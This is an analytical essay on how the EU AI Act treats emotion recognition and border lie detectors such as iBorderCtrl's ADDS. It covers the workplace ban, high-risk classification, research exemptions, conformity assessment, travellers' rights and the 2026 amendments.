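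The argument from duration has some force, although one wrong flag could harm an asylum seeker more than a year of monitoring harms an office worker. The argument from purpose works only if the software can catch smugglers, which the evidence behind recital 44 gives reason to doubt. Higher stakes at the border do not make the software more reliable. A better defence would be that some border tools may one day pass a proper test, and that the high-risk rules are a way to find out which. But the same could be said of workplace tools, and the legislators banned those without waiting for the tests.

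### One border agency, two cameras

Suppose a border agency puts two cameras in a passport booth, one facing the guard and one facing the traveller, and runs the same emotion recognition software on both. It uses the guard's results in her annual appraisal and the traveller's results to decide whether to question him further.

The camera on the guard is illegal because the agency is using an AI system to infer emotions from her face, the booth is her workplace, and an appraisal is neither a medical nor a safety purpose. The Act applies to public bodies too, and the European Commission confirms that this includes Frontex. The guard's agreement would not make the camera legal, because the article has no exception for consent. The agency might have a case under the safety exception if it said that it was watching for dangerous levels of stress in guards who carry guns, but it would have to show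 a specific danger and keep the data out of the appraisal.

Article 5(1)(f) does not ban the camera pointed at the traveller, because the traveller is neither at work nor in education. The system's accuracy and its consequences for the traveller do not affect this. The Act classifies the system as high-risk instead.

A camera aimed at travellers will sometimes also record a guard. The Commission discusses a similar case, software that looks for aggression in a stadium and also scans the security staff. It considers such a system outside the ban because assessing employees is not its main aim, but the operator must take precautions to avoid scanning them and make sure they face no adverse consequences. The same reasoning would probably leave a lorry driver waiting at a border crossing unprotected, even though he is at work.

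Other parts of Article 5 might still cover a camera used on travellers. In its 2026 draft, the European Commission says that a tool meant to detect "criminal intent" from gaze or speech may fall under the ban on predicting crime solely from a person's profile or personality traits. A system that ranks migrants' trustworthiness over time and across contexts may amount to banned social scoring. But a tool that analyses voice stress or tiny facial movements is not illegal merely because it misreads stress or cultural differences. These other bans are therefore unlikely to cover an ordinary border lie detector, which Article 5(1)(f) does not ban.

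### Fines and enforcement

Breaches of Article 5 carry the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or, for a company, up to 7% of worldwide annual turnover if that is more. The maximum for EU institutions and agencies is €1.5 million. Each member state decides whether its own authorities can be fined, so a national border agency that broke the ban by reading its guards' emotions might face no fine.

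For the first six months, there were no fines and no regulators in charge of the ban. The European Commission noted that people could still ask a national court for an injunction. It said that the provisions on enforcement and penalties would apply from 2 August 2025, and that member states had to designate their regulators by then. Many of the arrangements were late. In *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the European Parliament and Council cited delays in setting up national governance. *EU AI Act Enforcement*, a guide by the software company Belitsoft, gives a later date, 2 August 2026, for the right to complain to a regulator and for regulators' full powers of investigation.

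No authority appears to have issued a fine or formal decision under Article 5(1)(f) by early December 2026. The enforcement system was set up only recently, so this is weak evidence that employers are complying. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* also describes supervision as "highly fragmented and decentralized". The European Data Protection Supervisor, who called for a general ban on emotion recognition in 2021, is responsible for enforcing the Act against EU bodies such as Frontex.

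### The 2026 amendments and the duty to review

Regulation 2026/1744, also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended Article 5 but did not change the ban on emotion recognition. The amendments, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), add two prohibitions, one on AI that produces realistic intimate images, video or audio of identifiable people without their consent, and one on AI that produces child sexual abuse material. Both have applied since 2 December 2026. Two further paragraphs define the scope of these new bans and do not affect workplaces, schools or borders.

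Article 112(1) requires the Commission to assess every year whether the list of banned practices in Article 5 needs changing, and to report to Parliament and the Council. The Commission can amend the list of high-risk uses in Annex III through delegated acts, which are secondary rules that take effect unless Parliament or the Council objects. It cannot amend Article 5 this way. Extending the ban to borders would require a new law, agreed by Parliament and by the governments that kept borders out of the ban in 2023.

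The 2026 amendments came into force less than two years after the Act, so Article 5 can change quickly when there is agreement. The European Parliament and Council explained the new prohibitions by pointing to the "widespread use" of AI tools that generate sexual images without consent. Opponents of border lie detectors would find it harder to make this argument, because Europe has so far only trialled the technology.

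## What would the AI Act require of a border lie detector?

Suppose a company offered a border agency a finished version of iBorderCtrl's interview system, with a lie detector like ADDS. Under the AI Act, the system would be high-risk but legal. The company would have to test and document it and declare its accuracy, and could probably certify its own compliance. The agency would have to assess the effects on people's rights and, in most cases, tell travellers it was using the system. These duties start on 2 December 2027. The agency would also need another law that allows it to use a lie detector, because the AI Act does not.

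Some of these answers depend on how regulators interpret the Act. On 19 May 2026 the European Commission published draft guidelines on high-risk systems, with several passages on lie detectors. According to the privacy software company Secure Privacy, the Commission took comments until 23 July and promised a final version by the end of the year. No final version appears to have come out by early December. It will not bind the courts, but the law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects national regulators to follow it.

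### Would a research project be exempt?

iBorderCtrl never got beyond trials, and a successor might hope to escape the Act as research. The amended text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2* contains two relevant exemptions. Article 2(6) exempts systems developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on any AI system before it reaches the market or enters service, but not testing in real-world conditions. That means temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or other simulated environment.

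Article 2(8) would exempt the Manchester suitcase experiment, which took place in a laboratory. It would not exempt the trials in Hungary, Latvia and Greece, where travellers took the interview before using working border crossings. The TRESSPASS trials are harder to classify because they took place at a real crossing and a real port, but volunteers played the travellers, which looks like a simulated environment. A developer could therefore avoid the rules on real-world testing by hiring actors, though it would learn less about real liars.

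A research consortium could still invoke the research exemption in Article 2(6), which does not exclude real-world testing. The EU agency that funded iBorderCtrl defended it in court as only research. But the exemption requires scientific research to be the system's "sole purpose", and iBorderCtrl's consortium had planned to approach legislators and border authorities about real use. A tool that helps guards choose whom to question has a purpose besides science, even while scientists are testing it. Article 2(6) probably would not cover such a tool, though no court appears to have ruled on the point.

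The developer would then have to meet the conditions in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60*. It must submit a testing plan to the market surveillance authority, the regulator that enforces the Act, which for border systems is normally the national data protection authority. If the regulator does not answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, unless national law forbids this. A trial may last up to six months, and the developer can extend it by up to another six if it notifies the regulator and gives reasons. iBorderCtrl's nine months of trials would have needed such an extension. The developer must also register the trial in a non-public section of the EU's database.

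Participants in a test must give informed consent under Article 61 and may withdraw without penalty. The system's results about them must also be reversible or possible to disregard. Police may test without consent if asking for it would make the test impossible, but the test must then have no negative effect on participants, and the developer must delete their data. This exception refers to law enforcement, so an ordinary immigration authority could not easily rely on it.

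### Why a lie detector counts as high-risk

The ban on emotion recognition does not extend to borders. In its draft guidelines, the European Commission concludes that the bans on live facial recognition and on exploiting vulnerable people do not cover lie detectors as such either. An interview is not live facial recognition, because the traveller takes part actively and the software does not search a database to find out who she is. The ban on exploitation would apply only if someone designed or used the system to distort vulnerable people's behaviour in a way that caused significant harm.

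Point 7(a) of Annex III makes "polygraphs or similar tools" high-risk when migration, asylum or border authorities use them, or when others use them on an authority's behalf. A traditional polygraph uses sensors on the body to measure signs such as heart rate and sweating. The Commission also includes tools that look for deception in the voice, gaze, posture or facial muscles, and interview platforms that combine several signals. This describes both ADDS and AVATAR. One of the Commission's examples is an airport system that analyses a traveller's answers and behaviour while an officer asks questions, and gives the officer a "supplementary credibility indicator". Another analyses applicants' voices during visa interviews at a consulate.

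The developers of iBorderCtrl stressed that a guard, not the machine, would make the decision. The system would still be classified as high-risk, because the Commission treats human oversight as a requirement for high-risk systems.

Point 6(b) covers the same tools when law enforcement authorities use them. In a country such as Hungary, where police officers guard the border, it is unclear which of the two points applies, and the answer affects what travellers are entitled to know.

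A supplier might try to leave the high-risk category through Article 6(3), which exempts systems that only perform a narrow procedural task, improve work a human has already finished, check past decisions for patterns, or do preparatory work for an assessment. The supplier decides whether its product qualifies. The European Commission rejects the argument that a truthfulness score merely prepares for a guard's questioning, because the score evaluates an individual traveller and directly influences the examination. The exemption also excludes any system that profiles people. Profiling includes using personal data to evaluate someone's reliability or behaviour, which a lie detector would probably do.

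Splitting the product into parts would not avoid the high-risk rules either. The first networks in ADDS only find the face and eyes, and the Commission accepts that software that extracts facial landmarks to make recordings easier to review could pass the filter. But if those landmarks are used to calculate a deception score, the Commission treats all the parts as one high-risk system.

A more promising way around the rules is to let the officer, rather than the tool, judge whether the speaker is truthful. In its passage on police interviews, the Commission says point 6(b) does not cover a tool that transcribes an interview and flags changes in tone or pace, provided the tool draws no conclusion about truthfulness. It warns that such a tool may still count as emotion recognition. AVATAR did something similar at Nogales, where it marked answers in which the voice departed from the speaker's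 baseline. Classification depends on the purpose the supplier gives in its instructions and sales material. A supplier would have trouble denying that a kiosk with "Truth Assessments" in its name is meant to assess truthfulness, but might succeed with more discreet marketing.

### Who would check it?

Annex III lists emotion recognition separately from lie detection, in point 1(c). The European Commission distinguishes the two by purpose, with polygraphs used to infer deception and emotion recognition used to infer states such as sadness or anger. Some products do both because their designers treat fear as a sign of lying, and the entries for lie detection and emotion recognition then both apply.

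This affects the conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements before it goes on the market. According to the draft guidelines, a border system that also falls under point 1 "will be subject to a third-party conformity assessment", but the rule in the European Commission's *Article 43* is less strict.

| Classification | Who carries out the assessment |
|---|---|
| Border or police polygraph only, points 7(a) and 6(b) | The supplier |
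| Also emotion recognition, and the supplier has fully applied recognised standards | The supplier or an outside body, as the supplier chooses |
| Also emotion recognition, but standards are missing or only partly applied | An outside body |

These standards are technical specifications, mostly from European standards organisations, that set out the Act's general requirements in detail. They are late, and if they are still missing when a supplier wants to sell an emotion recognition system, an outside assessment will be compulsory. Suppliers usually choose and pay a private testing body to do this, but the regulator does it for systems that police, immigration or asylum authorities will use. For a system meant for Frontex, the regulator would be the European Data Protection Supervisor.

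ADDS produces a deception score without naming any emotion, so under the Commission's distinction its maker could probably assess it alone. The interview aid in TRESSPASS suggested emotions to the guard, which would bring it under point 1(c) even though its makers denied that it detected lies. It is odd that the bare score gets the lighter check, because it gives a guard nothing to question, whereas a guard told that a traveller is afraid can at least question that suggestion and ask what she might be afraid of.

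One could avoid this result by arguing that deceit is an intention, since the Act's definition of emotion recognition covers both emotions and intentions. The draft's passages on polygraphs do not settle the matter. The Commission could also remove the difference with a delegated act, because Article 43 lets it extend outside assessment to the other entries in Annex III.

### Could ADDS meet the requirements?

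The version of ADDS that the Manchester researchers published would struggle to meet Article 10, which requires training and test data that are relevant and sufficiently representative of the people on whom an agency will use the system. The supplier must also consider the geographical setting and look for biases. The thirty-two volunteers in the suitcase experiment do not represent the people who cross from Serbia into Hungary. The supplier would also find it hard to avoid comparing error rates between ethnic groups, a comparison missing from the published work. It could lawfully collect the data for this, because a provision that the 2026 amendments moved to Article 4a lets suppliers process sensitive personal data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias.

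The Act's accuracy rules are a weaker constraint because they set no minimum. Article 15 requires a level of accuracy "appropriate" to the system's purpose, and the supplier must state that level and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions. Article 9 requires the supplier to choose its metrics and thresholds before testing. The Manchester team, by contrast, set its cut-off scores by hand using data from the same experiment. A supplier that followed these rules could still advertise 75% accuracy without saying what share of flagged travellers would be honest. A regulator would have to ask for that figure to judge whether the tool was useful at a border.

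The supplier must also run a risk management process for as long as the system is in use, keep technical documentation, and build in automatic logging. Under Article 14, it must design the system so that a guard can understand the system's limits and ignore its output. The agency must assign oversight to people with suitable training and authority. The officers' confusion at Nogales suggests that this requirement matters in practice.

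Before first using the system, the agency must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment under Article 27. The assessment must describe who is likely to be affected, what harm they might suffer, how staff will oversee the system and how people can complain. The agency must then send the results to the regulator. The 2026 amendments allow it to reuse parts of the impact assessment that data protection law already requires, which saves work but could encourage copying.

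Both the supplier and the agency have to register the system in a non-public section of the EU database, which only the Commission and the regulators can see. The entry does not include the summary of the rights assessment that public bodies must register for most other high-risk systems. A company that breaches these duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, less than half the maximum for a banned practice.

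### What travellers would learn

Article 26(11) requires an agency to tell people when a high-risk system helps it make decisions about them. Article 50(3) separately requires it to tell people about emotion recognition. Travellers would notice something unusual about an animated border guard, but they could easily miss a camera that analyses their faces while they talk to a human officer.

Both duties have exceptions for police work. Under Article 26(11), law enforcement authorities instead follow the EU's data protection directive for police, which lets national law delay or withhold information to protect an investigation. Article 50(3) does not apply to emotion recognition that the law permits for detecting, preventing or investigating crimes. An immigration officer would therefore have to tell travellers about the lie detector, but a police officer using it to look for smugglers might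 not.

The AI Act gives travellers who are told about the system no general right to see their score. The Intercept's reporter obtained hers through data protection law. Article 86 does give people a right to an explanation if an authority bases a decision on the system's output and the decision has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The authority must explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. A traveller refused entry could use this right, though EU or national law may restrict it. Someone who only had to answer extra questions would find it harder to show a serious enough effect.

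Even a successful request might reveal little about the score itself. An officer could explain that the system rated an answer as deceptive and that this led to a search. But with a system like ADDS, nobody could give a recognisable reason for the rating, because no theory connects its measurements to lying.

### Two and a half more years for older systems

The duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in Annex III because standards and national authorities were not ready. The postponement does not cover Article 60, so that article's conditions for real-world trials should already apply.

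The Act normally applies to systems already on the market or in service by December 2027 only once someone significantly changes their design. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

The date of the first unit determines when later identical units must meet the high-risk requirements. If one agency lawfully installed a lie detector in November 2027, the supplier could keep selling identical units to other agencies, and none would have to meet the requirements until August 2030 unless the design changed significantly. The problem is theoretical for now, because Europe's border lie detectors have not got beyond trials, but it gives suppliers a reason to sell a first unit early.

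### A place on the list is not permission

Annex III covers border lie detectors only "in so far as their use is permitted" under EU or national law. The European Commission explains that listing a use there therefore does not make it lawful. A supplier could meet every requirement in the Act and sell its system legally, but the border agency might still have no right to use it. The iBorderCtrl consortium had already written that deception detection at borders would need a statutory basis.

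A national parliament could try to provide one. Its law would have to respect the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which requires limits on a right to be necessary and proportionate. It would also have to respect EU rules on asylum, borders and data protection, including the ban on returning people to places where they face persecution.

A 2018 Court of Justice ruling provides a partial precedent. The Court ruled that Hungary could not use projective personality tests to establish whether a Nigerian asylum seeker was gay. It considered the intrusion into his private life disproportionate to its purpose, and observed that an asylum seeker's consent to such tests is not necessarily free. A lie detector raises similar problems of consent and reliability. But those tests probed an especially intimate part of a person's life, so the Court might be more tolerant of a short interview about travel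 plans.

### A weaker regime for migrants?

The #ProtectNotSurveil coalition objects that the final Act created a separate and weaker set of rules for police and migration authorities. The Act's treatment of lie detectors gives good grounds for this objection. The ban that protects job applicants does not extend to asylum seekers, and a refugee lawyer cannot use the public database to find out whether an agency has bought such a system. The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for national security, and a government might try to claim that exemption for border screening.

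The national security exclusion is probably the least serious of these worries. Ordinary border control has other purposes, such as checking whether a visitor meets the conditions for entry, and legislators would be unlikely to have listed border systems in Annex III if the exclusion covered them all. The exclusion could apply to an intelligence service that used the same software only for its own work.

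Defenders of the Act can also answer that a closed register still allows some scrutiny. Regulators can see the entries and receive the results of rights assessments. Under the amended Article 77, equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights can obtain documents through the regulator when they need them for their work. Asylum and data protection law also still apply, and a court could use them to stop a lie detector that the AI Act allows.

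Most of these safeguards rely on officials to act. A traveller can go to court only if she learns about the system, and she will need evidence that it works badly. Outsiders could criticise ADDS because the Manchester researchers had published their experiment. The AI Act would require a supplier to give accuracy figures to the agency and the regulator, but neither would have to publish them.
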